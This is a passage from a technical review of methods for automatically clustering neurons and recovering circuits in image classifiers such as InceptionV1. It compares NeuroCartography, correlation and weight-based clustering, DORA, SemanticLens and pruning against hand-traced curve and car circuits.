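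The rule also compares neurons in pairs, so a group can include neurons that don't match each other. Neuron A can match B on one photograph and B can match C on another, while A and C never fire in the same place. Polysemantic neurons are the obvious candidates for B. If, for simplicity, we assume that half of the top images for the cat-and-car neuron 4e:55 show cats and half show cars, it could share up to 100 photographs with a pure cat neuron and as many with a pure car neuron. That gives a similarity of 0.33 in each case, which would almost certainly bring them together in the first pass. In the second pass, 4e:55 would need only one good match with each. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot split this neuron and assign each of its meanings to the right group.

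Hashing was probably unnecessary for InceptionV1. A computer can quickly compare the 114,960 pairs of top-image sets in mixed3b directly, and it would get the same answer on every run, whereas hashing can join a borderline pair in one run and separate it in the next. Park and colleagues report that the whole computation took less than 24 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors. The slowest part was computing the activation maps for all the photographs, which took about five hours per pass. Hashing saves more time in networks with much wider layers.

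### What happened to the curve detectors

The system produces some convincing groups, and online workers judged its groups to be nearly as cohesive as hand-picked ones. In mixed4c it groups neurons 460 and 483, which both respond to dogs' faces, and in mixed5b it groups four neurons that respond to watermarks printed over photographs. But the catalogue doesn't cover either layer, so neither of these groups can count as recovering anything in it.

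The first pass grouped the curve detectors of mixed3b, but the second did not. Park and colleagues noticed this while tracing how a group of neurons excites others in later layers. Their explanation is that the detectors are highly selective for orientation, so they fire in different regions of an image.

For example, a photograph of a clock can rank among the top images of all ten detectors because the rim contains an arc at every orientation, so the first pass will tend to group them. But the detector for upward-facing arcs fires along the top of the rim, and the one for left-facing arcs fires along the left side, so their activation maps hardly overlap.

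A rough model gives an idea of how far apart two detectors can be before the second pass separates them. Suppose that each detector fires along the part of the rim within 45 degrees of its preferred orientation, which makes an arc of 90 degrees. If the preferences of two detectors differ by $\delta$ degrees, with $\delta$ below 90, their overlap is

$$s_x=\frac{90-\delta}{90+\delta}.$$

Ten evenly spaced detectors would be 36 degrees apart, so neighbours would overlap by 54/126, or 0.43. Even with 100 photographs of clocks, two neighbours would have only about a 0.6% chance of matching. They would need to be within about 23 degrees of each other for a 50% chance. The real detectors are unevenly spaced, so a close pair might survive. Park and colleagues don't report whether any pair did, how many of the ten they checked, or which other neurons the first pass had put in the same group.

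Whether the split is a failure depends on what the groups are for. Park and colleagues set out to find neurons that detect the same concept, such as the faces of different breeds of dog, and a curve that faces up differs from one that faces left. A later neuron that detects circles needs an upper arc at the top and a left arc on the left, and would not work if the two were swapped. By this standard, the second pass groups the neurons more finely than the catalogue does, and arguably more accurately.

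The second pass still fails if the aim is to recover the family. The catalogue's grouping records that ten neurons do the same job at ten angles, and the second pass loses that information. Map overlap is close to zero both for two curve detectors at right angles and for a curve detector and a neuron that responds to some unrelated texture elsewhere in the picture, so the score can't be used to distinguish a rotated version of a neuron from an unrelated one. Going back to the first pass doesn't help much, because it would also include neurons that merely respond to other parts of a clock.

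By the same reasoning, the second pass should separate most of the fifteen high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a, because they cover a full circle of orientations. It should keep the black-and-white detectors in the same layer together, because they have no preferred angle and should fire over the same grey areas. Checking these predictions against the catalogue's JSON files would show whether orientation causes the splits.

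### Correlation, with and without position

The obvious alternative to overlap is correlation, which uses the size of each response and not just whether it is positive. If a program correlates two neurons position by position, curve detectors at different angles come out as unrelated, for the same reason as before. The program can instead reduce each map to a single number per photograph and correlate those numbers. Then it no longer matters where on the clock each detector fired, and the ten should come out as similar. So should many other neurons that respond to strong outlines, because photographs full of outlines excite all of them.

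Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, take the second approach. They add up the absolute values of a neuron's pre-activations over each map, rank the photographs by this total, and use the squared Spearman correlation between two neurons' rankings as their similarity. Using ranks allows for nonlinear relationships. They use pre-activations because they expect how far a neuron falls below zero to be informative too.

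As a side effect, the absolute values give the paired Gabor filters of conv2d0 the highest possible similarity, because the two filters in a pair differ only in sign and so have the same total on every photograph. Map overlap would give them the lowest possible similarity, since they never fire at the same position. The catalogue puts both in one family. Both scores are right about the responses, because the two filters react to the same edges but to opposite sides of them.

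### Clustering by connections

A program can also group neurons without showing the network a single photograph. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat the network as a graph in which every neuron is a point and every connection is a line. In a convolutional network, the strength $A_{ij}$ of a line is the sum of the absolute weights in the small filter that leads from one neuron to the other. Lines exist only between adjacent layers. The aim is to cut the graph into $k$ groups with strong connections inside and weak ones between them, which they measure by the normalised cut:

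$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the lines that leave group $X_i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum, over the group's neurons, of the strengths of all their lines. A low value means a clean division. Finding the best division exactly is intractable for large graphs, so Filan and colleagues approximate it with spectral clustering. This method calculates $k$ eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph, uses them to give each neuron $k$ coordinates, and groups neurons whose coordinates are close. They set $k$ to 12.

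Neurons in the same layer are not connected to each other in this graph. They are grouped when they connect strongly to the same neurons in the layers before and after, so a group is more like a piece of a circuit than a family of similar neurons. Curve detectors might well be grouped together because they take input from similar neurons in mixed3a, but the group would probably also include those inputs. Absolute weights also ignore the difference between excitation and inhibition, so a method based on them would tend to group the black-and-white detector in mixed3a with the colour detectors that suppress it, even though it fires when they are inactive.

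To test whether such divisions exist at all, Filan and colleagues compared each trained network with copies in which they had shuffled the connection strengths within each layer. Six networks trained on ImageNet, including InceptionV1's successor Inception-V3, were each more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Inception-V3 also had a low n-cut in absolute terms, which they attribute to its modular architecture. Architecture could also affect the groups found in InceptionV1, where all the curve-related neurons of mixed3b sit in the 5×5 branch, so a weight-based group that contained the curve detectors might just be that branch.

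Hod and colleagues then tested whether such groups are meaningful. They grouped neurons in several image classifiers by weights and by activation correlations, split each group by layer, and compared each part with 19 random sets of the same number of neurons from the same layer. To score a part, they synthesised an image that activated all its neurons as strongly as possible at once. They call a part coherent if a single image can do this unusually well, and they use this automatic test in place of human judgement.

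In VGG-16, a plain convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, the synthesised images activated the weight-based pieces roughly 9% to 16% more strongly than random sets, and the activation-based pieces 12% to 14% more strongly. Hod and colleagues conclude that there is no clear difference between clustering by weights and clustering by activations, which surprised them because the weights-only method uses no information about how the network behaves on real images. However, in their results for a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the activation-based pieces scored about twice as high as random sets, while the weight-based pieces scored about the same as random sets or worse.

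The pieces were not specialised for particular classes. Disabling one spread the damage more evenly over the classes, on average, than disabling a random set of neurons did. This fits the catalogue, which describes detectors for general shapes and textures. But the coherence score is a weak test of whether the pieces are families, because one image can excite neurons that detect different things. A picture of a street can excite both car and road neurons, just as a picture of a clock can excite all ten curve detectors. The score also counts strongly negative pre-activations as responses, so a piece can score well even if the image suppresses half its neurons.

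### Grouping neurons by their effects

The measures based on responses all concern what excites a neuron. One can also group neurons by what they do to the network's output. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, call the first kind of measure upstream and the second downstream, and compare the two directly. Their simplest upstream measure is the absolute covariance of two neurons' responses over a set of $K$ inputs. One of their downstream measures uses the derivatives of the network's last-layer values $y_m$ with respect to the neurons' responses $h_i$ and $h_j$:

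$$S_{ij}=\frac1K\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_m \frac{\partial y_m}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{\partial y_m}{\partial h_j}\right|$$

The program evaluates the derivatives separately for each input $k$. The score is high when a small increase in either neuron pushes the outputs consistently in the same direction, or consistently in opposite directions. Lange and colleagues tried four measures, each with and without normalisation, and grouped the neurons of each layer by maximising a quantity called modularity. If $\tilde A_{ij}$ is the similarity of two different neurons, scaled so that all the entries add up to one, and $a_i$ is the sum of row $i$, then

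$$Q=\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same group}}\big(\tilde A_{ij}-a_i a_j\big).$$

The product $a_i a_j$ is the similarity expected if neurons $i$ and $j$ kept their overall levels of similarity but had no special relation to each other. Subtracting it prevents the trivial solution of putting all neurons in one group, and the calculation determines the number of groups. In NeuroCartography, the thresholds determine this number, while in spectral clustering someone has to choose it as $k$.

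The upstream measures mostly gave similar groupings to one another, and so did the downstream measures, but the groupings from the two kinds had little in common. The networks were small and fully connected, so the result may not carry over to InceptionV1, though the catalogue suggests that it could in places. An upstream measure would tend to group the catalogue's triangle detectors with other neurons that fire for triangles, while a downstream measure would tend to group them with other neurons that help to find edges, since later layers seem to use them mostly for that. If the two kinds of measure differ this much, a low score against the catalogue may just mean that a program grouped neurons by use while the team had mostly grouped them by appearance.

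### Work from 2025 and 2026

Several recent projects apply the same ideas to transformers, the type of network behind language models, and to models that combine language with images. They study other networks, so they can't establish what happens to InceptionV1's curve detectors, but some address weaknesses of the 2021 methods.

Clustering methods differ in how they treat the sign of a correlation. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) correlates 4,096 units over 1,000 samples and links each unit to the 20 others with which it correlates most strongly, keeping the sign of each correlation. It then uses the Leiden method to search the graph for densely connected communities, with a score that rewards positive links inside a group and penalises negative ones. This produced between 6 and 87 communities per layer. A signed score like this would put a Gabor filter and its opposite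 in different groups, whereas the squared correlations used by Hod and colleagues would put them together. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also builds a correlation graph for each layer, in models that process images and text, and cautions that such a graph shows which neurons are active together, not how they are wired.

*FlowGenesis* (2026), which concerns networks that add and remove neurons during training, includes a check that NeuroCartography lacks. It groups neurons by their correlations on part of a sample of 1,000 test examples, then plots the correlations again on the held-out examples, with the neurons in the same order. Blocks that reappear are unlikely to be accidents of the sample. The same check would be useful for the rule that one matching photograph is enough, since a pair that matched only by accident should rarely match again on new photographs.

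Sometimes a group splits because of the grouping algorithm. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) studied networks trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) and found that the widely used Louvain algorithm wrongly subdivided modules. A modified version detected them across several layers. For the curve detectors, the geometry of the clock rim makes the similarity score a more likely cause than the algorithm, but rerunning the second pass with exact overlaps and a different grouping rule would be an easy way to check.

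*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) goes furthest in grouping neurons by their downstream effects. It links neurons in a language model that repeatedly contribute to the same predictions, uses the Leiden algorithm to find communities among them, and tests each community on new prompts. A community counts as necessary if disabling its neurons substantially changes the model's prediction of the next word. Some communities span several layers, which NeuroCartography's groups cannot do. Many prompts remained unexplained, possibly because the computation behind them involves too many neurons. In an image classifier, a similar method would presumably group a curve detector with other neurons that help recognise clocks. This would help explain a prediction but would not yield a family of curve detectors.

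Two other projects change what is clustered, which could help with polysemantic neurons. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) takes one neuron at a time and clusters the image patches that activate it strongly, so each cluster represents one typical response. For 4e:55, this could separate the cats from the cars, which NeuroCartography cannot do. *NeuronEye* (2026) works on a model that answers questions about images. It clusters the dimensions of a sparse representation, which in InceptionV1 would correspond more to directions than to ordinary neurons. Many of these dimensions respond to one localised, recognisable pattern. Clustering should work better on such units than on raw neurons, because fewer of them will link unrelated groups.

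None of these changes would bring the curve family back together, since that requires a score that ignores rotation. Neuroscientists who study the visual cortex have the same problem with cells that prefer different angles. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (2025) cites a 2019 paper by Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues on rotation-invariant clustering of neurons in the primary visual cortex. For InceptionV1, one could turn each photograph by an angle $\theta$ and define the similarity of two neurons as

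$$S_{ij}=\max_\theta\ \mathrm{corr}\big(h_i(x),\,h_j(R_\theta x)\big),$$

where $R_\theta x$ is the rotated photograph, $h_i(x)$ is the neuron's highest response to photograph $x$, and the correlation runs over many photographs. If neuron $j$ detects the same curve as neuron $i$ at another angle, some rotation should make their responses agree closely. A neuron for an unrelated texture should not agree well at any angle, although taking the best of many rotations will raise every score a little. The highest response has to come from a small crop with a single curve in it, because a whole clock excites all the detectors however one turns it.

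## Finding a detector's relatives through embeddings and connections

NeuroCartography groups neurons within one layer at a time. It also gives each neuron a position in a space shared by all nine Inception blocks, so a user can start from one detector and look for related neurons in any block. Park and colleagues call this neuron embedding. Another way to find related neurons is to follow the weights that connect a detector to neurons in other layers. Either method might find more members of a family once one is known.

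### How a neuron gets its vector

The embedding uses the same lists of 200 top photographs per neuron as the first clustering pass. For each photograph, the program collects the neurons whose lists include it, shuffles them, and pairs each neuron with the next one in the shuffled order. If neurons A, B, C and D share a photograph and the shuffle gives the order C, A, D, B, the training pairs are CA, AD and DB.

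A photograph shared by $n$ neurons yields $n-1$ pairs this way, instead of $n(n-1)/2$. With 200 photographs each, 10,000 neurons produce at most two million of the roughly 50 million possible pairs. The shuffle also helps because any two of the $n$ neurons end up next to each other with probability $2/n$, so a photograph that excites hundreds of neurons adds little evidence that any two of them are related.

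Training can bring together neurons that never form a pair. If A pairs with B and B pairs with C, then A and C both move towards B and so towards each other. Park and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it usually is. But if B is polysemantic, it can link unrelated neurons, as it can in the clustering.

The program looks for vectors $V_i$ that minimise the loss

$$J=\sum_{(i,j)\in D}\Big(-\log p_{ij}-\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\big[(1-p_{im})(1-p_{jm})\big]\Big).$$

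Here $D$ is the set of training pairs, and $p_{ij}=\sigma(V_i\cdot V_j)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term is small when the two neurons in a pair have long vectors that point the same way. With this term alone, the program could give every neuron the same long vector. The second term prevents this by negative sampling. For each pair, the program draws $M=10$ neurons at random from the same layer and penalises the pair for resembling them.

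A randomly drawn neuron may be a relative. For a curve detector in mixed3b, ten draws from the other 479 neurons have about a 17% chance of including at least one of the other nine curve detectors. When that happens, the update pushes the two detectors apart, and the photographs they share have to outweigh that push.

### One update on a toy pair

To reduce the loss, the program moves each vector a small step against the loss's derivative. For a single pair, the derivative with respect to $V_i$ is

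$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial V_i}=-(1-p_{ij})\,V_j+\sum_{m}p_{im}\,V_m ,$$

and the update is $V_i\leftarrow V_i-\gamma\,\partial J/\partial V_i$, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate. The first term pulls $V_i$ towards its partner, more strongly if the two are still dissimilar. The second pushes it away from the randomly drawn neurons, more strongly if it resembles them.

Suppose a dog-face neuron has the vector $V_i=(1,0)$, a dog-tail neuron has $V_j=(0,1)$, and the program has drawn one car neuron with $V_m=(1,-1)$. The dot products are 0 for face and tail, 1 for face and car, and −1 for tail and car. Applying $\sigma$ gives 0.5, 0.731 and 0.269, so the derivatives are

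$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial V_i}=-0.5\,(0,1)+0.731\,(1,-1)=(0.731,\,-1.231),$$

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial V_j}=-0.5\,(1,0)+0.269\,(1,-1)=(-0.231,\,-0.269).$$

With $\gamma=0.1$, the face neuron moves to $(0.927,\,0.123)$ and the tail neuron to $(0.023,\,1.027)$. Their dot product rises from 0 to 0.15, the dot product between face and car falls from 1 to 0.80, and the loss falls from 2.32 to 2.11. Park and colleagues use $\gamma=0.01$ and go through the data 30 times. They chose these settings because the resulting picture looked good. Their $\gamma$ would raise the dot product between face and tail to only 0.015.

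### What the flat map can distort

The program draws the picture by using the UMAP algorithm to reduce the vectors to two dimensions. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours in the original space, with stronger links for closer neighbours, then arranges the points on a plane so that linked points lie close together and others don't.

A flat map can't preserve all the distances between neurons. In three dimensions, four neurons can all be equally far from one another, but on a plane only three can, so the fourth has to be placed too near or too far. UMAP also measures closeness relative to each point's surroundings, which can make a loose group and a tight one look equally dense. The gap between two groups is a poor guide to how different they are. Close neighbours on the map are more reliable, but still worth checking against the original vectors.

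Even in the original space, nearby neurons tend to share top photographs, directly or through other neurons, but they need not detect the same thing. Park and colleagues describe a dog-face neuron that lies some way from the others in its cluster. Its closest neighbors include a neuron for furry bodies in mixed4e and one for furry heads in mixed4d. Such neighbors help show what goes with a dog's face, but are less helpful for finding more dog-face detectors.

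The ten curve detectors of mixed3b are probably fairly close together on the map, since the first clustering pass grouped them using the same lists. Neurons for clock hands and round rims would probably be there too. Park and colleagues don't report where the curve detectors are, so this part of the system gives no evidence that it recovered them.

### The watermark neurons

The clearest discovery from the map is that a few neurons lying very far from all the others respond to watermarks, the text or logos that photo agencies print across their pictures. When Park and colleagues selected one of them, 5b:337, the most closely related neurons included 5b:86, 4c:342 and 4e:296, which also respond to watermarks. The embedding therefore connected similar neurons in three different layers, which the clustering cannot do.

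Park and colleagues attribute the isolation to the fact that a watermark can appear on a picture of a car, a dog or a pineapple. Watermark neurons share top photographs with one another, but only occasionally with any one neuron that detects what the picture shows. This fits how the training works, since random draws keep pushing a neuron away from the rest of its layer and few shared photographs pull it back.

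The size of the gap on the map is weak evidence because UMAP can distort such gaps. The example patches are better evidence, as is the second clustering pass, which also grouped the watermark neurons of mixed5b. Park and colleagues did not test whether the neurons respond to watermarks added to clean photographs.

### DORA: nearness by extreme activations

In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) ran that kind of test on similar neurons in other networks. They searched for detectors that a network should not have, such as watermark detectors, by looking for neurons unlike the rest of their layer.

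The distance between two neurons depends on how each responds to the images that most excite the other. The program splits a set of photographs into $n$ blocks and takes from each block the photograph that most excites neuron $i$. Using several blocks makes the result depend less on a single unusual photograph. For instance, the photographs that most excite one classifier's "Siberian husky" output show several dogs pulling a sled, a scene that belongs to a different class.

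Let $\mu^i_j$ be the average response of neuron $j$ to the images chosen for neuron $i$, after the program has put all responses on a common scale. Each neuron's images then give a pair of numbers, and the distance depends on the angle between the two pairs:

$$r_{ij}=(\mu^i_i,\ \mu^i_j),\qquad r_{ji}=(\mu^j_i,\ \mu^j_j),\qquad d=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{1-\cos(r_{ij},r_{ji})}.$$

If each neuron responds with 5 to its own images and 4 to the other's, the pairs are (5, 4) and (4, 5), and the distance is 0.11. If each responds with 0 to the other's images, the pairs are (5, 0) and (0, 5), and the distance is 0.71. A second version of the measure uses the average responses of all the neurons in the layer, so it measures how similarly the whole layer responds to the two sets of images.

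This measure lets a person look at the few images that produce a small distance. In the ResNet18 classifier, the outputs for "zebra" and "lionfish" are close, and the shared images show black and white stripes. The outputs for "broom" and "safe" are also close, but their shared feature is a watermark.

The photographs can mislead if they don't show what the neuron detects. One neuron in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, responds to *Star Wars*, but ImageNet contains no *Star Wars* pictures. DORA therefore replaces the photographs with feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that need no dataset. In experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, InceptionV1 processed such images similarly to photographs only in the last third of the network. This is less of a concern for Bykov and colleagues, who work mostly with late layers, than it would be for mixed3b.

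They tested the distances on output neurons, whose classes are known, in eight networks trained on ImageNet. They compared them with four measures of distance between the class names, three based on WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy, and one on word vectors. The average correlation was 0.50 for the whole-layer version with photographs, 0.43 for a distance based on ordinary correlations between responses, and 0.40 for the whole-layer version with synthetic images. The synthetic version's only clear advantage over ordinary correlation here is that it needs no photographs. Closeness of meaning is only a rough stand-in for visual similarity.

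Bykov and colleagues also tested whether a program could pick out neurons that don't belong. They trained one network on 200 classes of ordinary pictures and ten classes of handwritten digits, then ran five outlier-detection methods on the distances between its outputs. They scored the results by AUC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. Averaged over the five methods, the pairwise distance scored 0.90 with photographs and 0.89 with synthetic images, against 0.80 for ordinary correlation. But scores varied widely with the outlier method. The whole-layer distance with photographs scored 1.00 with two methods and 0.67 with another.

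Bykov and colleagues searched real networks using the local outlier factor, which flags a point if its surroundings are emptier than those of its neighbours. It flagged a few of the 512 neurons near the output of ResNet18. The synthetic images for neuron 154 look like Chinese characters, so the researchers printed random Chinese characters on copies of ordinary photographs and tested how well the neuron distinguished the copies from the originals. The AUC was 0.94, and the neuron's nearest neighbours were also sensitive to the characters. In MobileNetV2, four of the 13 flagged neurons showed the same kind of pattern.

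The search did less well in other cases. In DenseNet121, Bykov and colleagues found a neuron for Latin text only after widening the search from the most unusual 1% of neurons to 3.5%. In CLIP, the strongest outlier responds to white backgrounds, and the other five seem to detect rare but legitimate things. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that unwanted detectors would not be outliers if they made up a large part of a layer. They also note that polysemantic neurons cause trouble, because the measure averages over images of unrelated things.

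DORA's distance would probably not group the whole curve family together. A feature visualisation for one curve detector shows a curve at one angle, and a detector for curves at right angles to it would not fire on that image, so the two would be about as far apart as unrelated neurons. With pre-activations, they could be even farther apart. If each detector's response is 5 to its own curve and −2 to the other's, the distance is 0.92, compared with 0.71 for neurons that don't respond to each other's images. Detectors at neighbouring angles should be close, though, so someone could perhaps find the family by moving from one neighbour to the next.

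### SemanticLens: nearness according to another model

The distances in NeuroCartography and DORA come from the network under study. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, instead place each neuron in the space of a separate model such as CLIP. For example, CLIP can turn each of the images that activate a neuron most strongly into a vector, and the average of those vectors can represent the neuron. Because CLIP gives matching pictures and captions similar vectors, neurons can be compared with words as well as with one another.

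A user can then type a phrase and retrieve the neurons closest to it, without first finding a member of the family by eye. The shared space also lets users compare neurons from different networks, which have no activations in common. Dreyer and colleagues use it to label neurons and to check whether a network bases its decisions on what it should.

Two neurons are near each other in this space if the other model represents their content as similar. If CLIP's embeddings change little with the angle of a curve, all ten curve detectors could end up close together, which neither map overlap nor DORA is likely to achieve. But CLIP learned from captions, and captions for photographs of clocks rarely mention arcs. It might therefore place a curve detector near clocks, which is the mistake that Cammarata and colleagues avoided by looking beyond the top images.

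The last column of the table is inferred from how each measure works.

| Source | Two neurons are near when | Two curve detectors at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | They share top photographs, directly or through other neurons | Probably near, along with neurons for other parts of a clock |
| Bykov and colleagues | Each responds to the images that excite the other most | Probably far apart, at least with synthetic images |
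| Dreyer and colleagues | A separate model treats their content as similar | Depends on how much that model cares about angles |

### Following one curve neuron forward

NeuroCartography also has a tool called the concept cascade, which uses connections. The user clicks on a neuron or cluster, and the program sets every value in its activation map to 1, without any input image. It then passes this artificial activity through the network's weights and shows which neurons in later layers respond. For example, a cluster for dogs' faces in mixed4c leads to more specific detectors for furry dog faces, which matter for several breeds, and to a detector for bears' faces.

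Park and colleagues tried this on curves. They selected a detector for one orientation in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, activated it, and found curve detectors in other layers. They describe this as automatically discovering neurons that people had found by hand.

However, a person had to choose the starting neuron and already know that it detected curves. The program then found its relatives, which is useful but much easier than finding the family in a network nobody has studied. Park and colleagues show a few of the resulting neurons, but don't say how many curve detectors the cascade reached, how many it missed, or how many of the neurons it activated had nothing to do with curves. Their result therefore shows that the method can work, but doesn't measure how well it recovers the family.

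The cascade also cannot reach the other nine curve detectors in mixed3b from the first, because neurons in the same layer do not feed into one another. It can find related neurons in later layers, such as the curve neurons in mixed4a, but finding those in the same layer would need another method.

Filling the whole map with ones also throws away information. A map of ones corresponds to the same curve at every position at once. Leaving aside the 1×1 steps inside each block, the input that a later neuron $k$ gets from the chosen neuron $c$ is then

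$$\sum_{i,j} w_k(i,j,c)\cdot 1 ,$$

which is just the sum of the weights between them. Suppose a circle detector has a weight of +3 for upward-facing arcs at the top of its receptive field and −3 for the same arcs at the bottom. The sum is zero, and the cascade would miss a neuron that makes essential use of the curve detector. A detector for larger curves of the same orientation, with mostly positive weights, would respond. This may help the cascade to find more curve detectors, at the cost of missing some of the shapes that the network builds from them.

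When a user explores a single class, NeuroCartography rates connections using real photographs. It combines the source neuron's activation map with the weights that lead to the target, takes the highest value, and counts the photographs of the class for which that connection is a major path. This keeps the spatial arrangement, but the result depends on the class. It would show how curves contribute to clocks more readily than how they contribute to curves in general.

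### What the hand-traced curve circuit contains

A circuit is a set of neurons and the connections through which they compute something. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), the sequel to the study of how curve neurons behave, sets the most demanding standard for an automatic method. It explains how the network builds curve neurons from line and edge detectors in earlier layers, and traces the neuron families involved back through those layers.

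To test their explanation, the team built a small network, setting its weights by hand according to what they had learned, and showed drawn curves to both it and the original network. The handmade curve neurons responded much like the original ones over a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence because a working copy needs both the right neurons and weights that put the lines in the right places.

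An automatic method could partly match this work by finding the same earlier neurons, or match it more fully by showing that the connections it keeps are enough to produce the same responses to curves.

### Recovering the car circuit

One automatic method has reproduced a circuit traced by hand in InceptionV1, though it was the circuit for cars. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, start from a set of example images that show the concept. For every neuron $m$ in one layer and $n$ in the next, their program calculates

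$$A_{mn}=\text{average over images of}\quad |a_m|\cdot\frac{\partial \lVert h_n\rVert}{\partial a_m},$$

where $a_m$ is the activation of $m$ and $\lVert h_n\rVert$ is the overall size of $n$'s activation map. The first factor is large if $m$ is active on the examples, and the second if a small increase in $m$ would make $n$ respond more. A neuron that is active but has no influence on the next layer gets a low score, as does an influential neuron that stays silent.

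The program then picks $k$ neurons per layer. It starts with the neurons in the first layer that have the highest total scores, and in each later layer picks those that receive the highest total score from the neurons already chosen. It then sweeps backwards and forwards through the layers, choosing each layer's neurons again by their connections to the current selection, until the selection stops changing.

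Olah and colleagues had traced the car circuit by starting from a car neuron in mixed4c, 4c:447, and looking at the three neurons in mixed4b with the largest weights to it. These detect windows, wheels and car bodies. Rajaram and colleagues gave their program 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars and set $k$ to 5. The result contained 4c:447 and all three mixed4b neurons (491, 237 and 373).

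As a test of recovery, this result is much better than the curve cascade because it has a reference list and a score of four out of four. The program didn't need to be given the car neuron in advance, though someone still had to name the concept and supply pictures of it. Its other picks in those two layers were two neurons in mixed4b and four in mixed4c. Rajaram and colleagues describe these six as selective for cars too, judging by their top images. Counting them as false positives would be unfair, because the original circuit was never meant to list every car neuron.

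Four neurons from one circuit is a very small test. Random picking is also too weak a baseline, because five random picks from a layer of several hundred neurons would hardly ever include the right three. A better baseline would be the five neurons in each layer that respond most strongly to the same photographs, since these might well include most of the car detectors.

Rajaram and colleagues did make that comparison in another experiment. They built a dataset called CatFish, in which each image combines objects from two ImageNet classes, such as a tabby cat and a pair of pyjamas, and each combination is its own label. They fine-tuned InceptionV1 on it and used 25 images of each single concept to find its circuit. Then they blocked information from passing through the circuit's first two layers. If the circuit represents the concept "tabby", the network should fail on every class that includes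 a tabby cat and still recognise the rest.

Blocking their circuits reduced accuracy on the affected classes far more than blocking the most active neurons did. Blocking random neurons, or those with the largest weights, had almost no effect. After losing the sports-car circuit, the network still recognized the loafer in a picture of a sports car and a loafer, but no longer recognized the car. It was about equally likely to label the picture as any of the classes that include a loafer.

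Large weights did poorly, even though Olah and colleagues had used weight size to trace the car circuit. They applied it to the inputs of a single neuron they already understood, then looked at what those inputs detected. Weight size doesn't seem to be enough without a person making such choices.

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska et al., 2026) criticises circuits of this kind because most methods for vision networks select neurons without explicitly modelling the connections between them. In the car circuit, for example, finding the window and wheel neurons does not show that the car neuron responds to windows above wheels. The hand-traced circuit is an explanation because it shows that relationship.

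The selection can also be brittle, because a slightly different set of example images may produce a different circuit. Żukowska et al. address this in *Certified Circuits* (2026) by randomly varying the examples, which lets them certify that a neuron's place in the circuit would stay the same after a limited number of changes to the dataset. A certified circuit can still be wrong, because the guarantee covers only its stability.

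### Pruning a network down to one detector

In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) select connections by choosing a target neuron and removing as much of the network before it as they can while keeping the neuron's responses the same. They remove kernels, the small blocks of weights that each connect one neuron to another. They don't retrain what remains, so the circuit was already there in the original network.

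Trying every combination of kernels would be impossible, so they estimate the importance of each one separately. Let $a$ be the contribution of a kernel at some position and $f$ the target's response. Removing that contribution changes $f$ by roughly $a\,\partial f/\partial a$, so the score of a kernel is

$$S=\text{average over positions of}\ \left|a\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\right| ,$$

added up over the images. The program keeps the kernels with the highest scores. The estimate holds for one small change at a time, and may fail when many kernels disappear together, so Hamblin and colleagues check the result against the original neuron.

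The pruning experiments covered 60 random neurons in each of several networks, including InceptionV1, and used 2,000 photographs. Success was measured by the correlation between the responses of the full and pruned networks. Choosing which kernels to keep by derivative-based scores preserved the responses better than choosing by weight size, in agreement with the CatFish result. Some neurons still responded almost normally with 0.1% of their kernels left, while others deteriorated quickly.

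In AlexNet, an older classifier, one neuron in the third layer has 12,864 kernels leading up to it. A circuit with only 13 of them produces responses highly correlated with the neuron's original ones, and a person can read it from start to finish. The circuit mainly detects a magenta dot in the middle right of the neuron's receptive field. Feature visualisation, one of the usual tools, had misleadingly suggested something much more complicated.

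The same technique can separate the meanings of a polysemantic neuron. One AlexNet neuron responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. Hamblin and colleagues pruned once to keep its responses to terriers and once to keep its responses to metal. Each circuit lost its responses to the other category sooner than its own, and the two circuits shared most of their first layer but much less of the later layers. When they split the images at random instead, the two circuits were nearly the same. This is good evidence that, in this case, the neuron combines two computations rather than detecting a hidden visual feature that terriers and metal cylinders share.

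### Has anyone recovered the curve circuit?

The closest experiment concerns an AlexNet neuron that seems to detect concentric circles. Hamblin and colleagues drew 90-degree arcs of different sizes and orientations, much as the curve study had, and recorded the neuron's responses. They then pruned the network to preserve the response to one arc. The remaining circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at that orientation, but no longer to arcs at other orientations. Pruning for a second arc left a different circuit, which shared fewer than a tenth of its kernels with the first.

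The circle detector combines separate parts for different angles, as expected from the studies done by hand. Drawings of right-angled corners suppressed the neuron, also through separate parts for different angles. This suppression may be how the neuron distinguishes circles from squares.

None of this work reproduces *Curve Circuits*. Hamblin and colleagues modelled their diagrams on the ones in that paper and say their method can automate them, but all their own diagrams and case studies come from AlexNet. For InceptionV1, they report how well pruning preserves responses but don't compare the surviving connections with those traced by hand. Rajaram and colleagues set out to recover InceptionV1's car circuit rather than its curve circuit.

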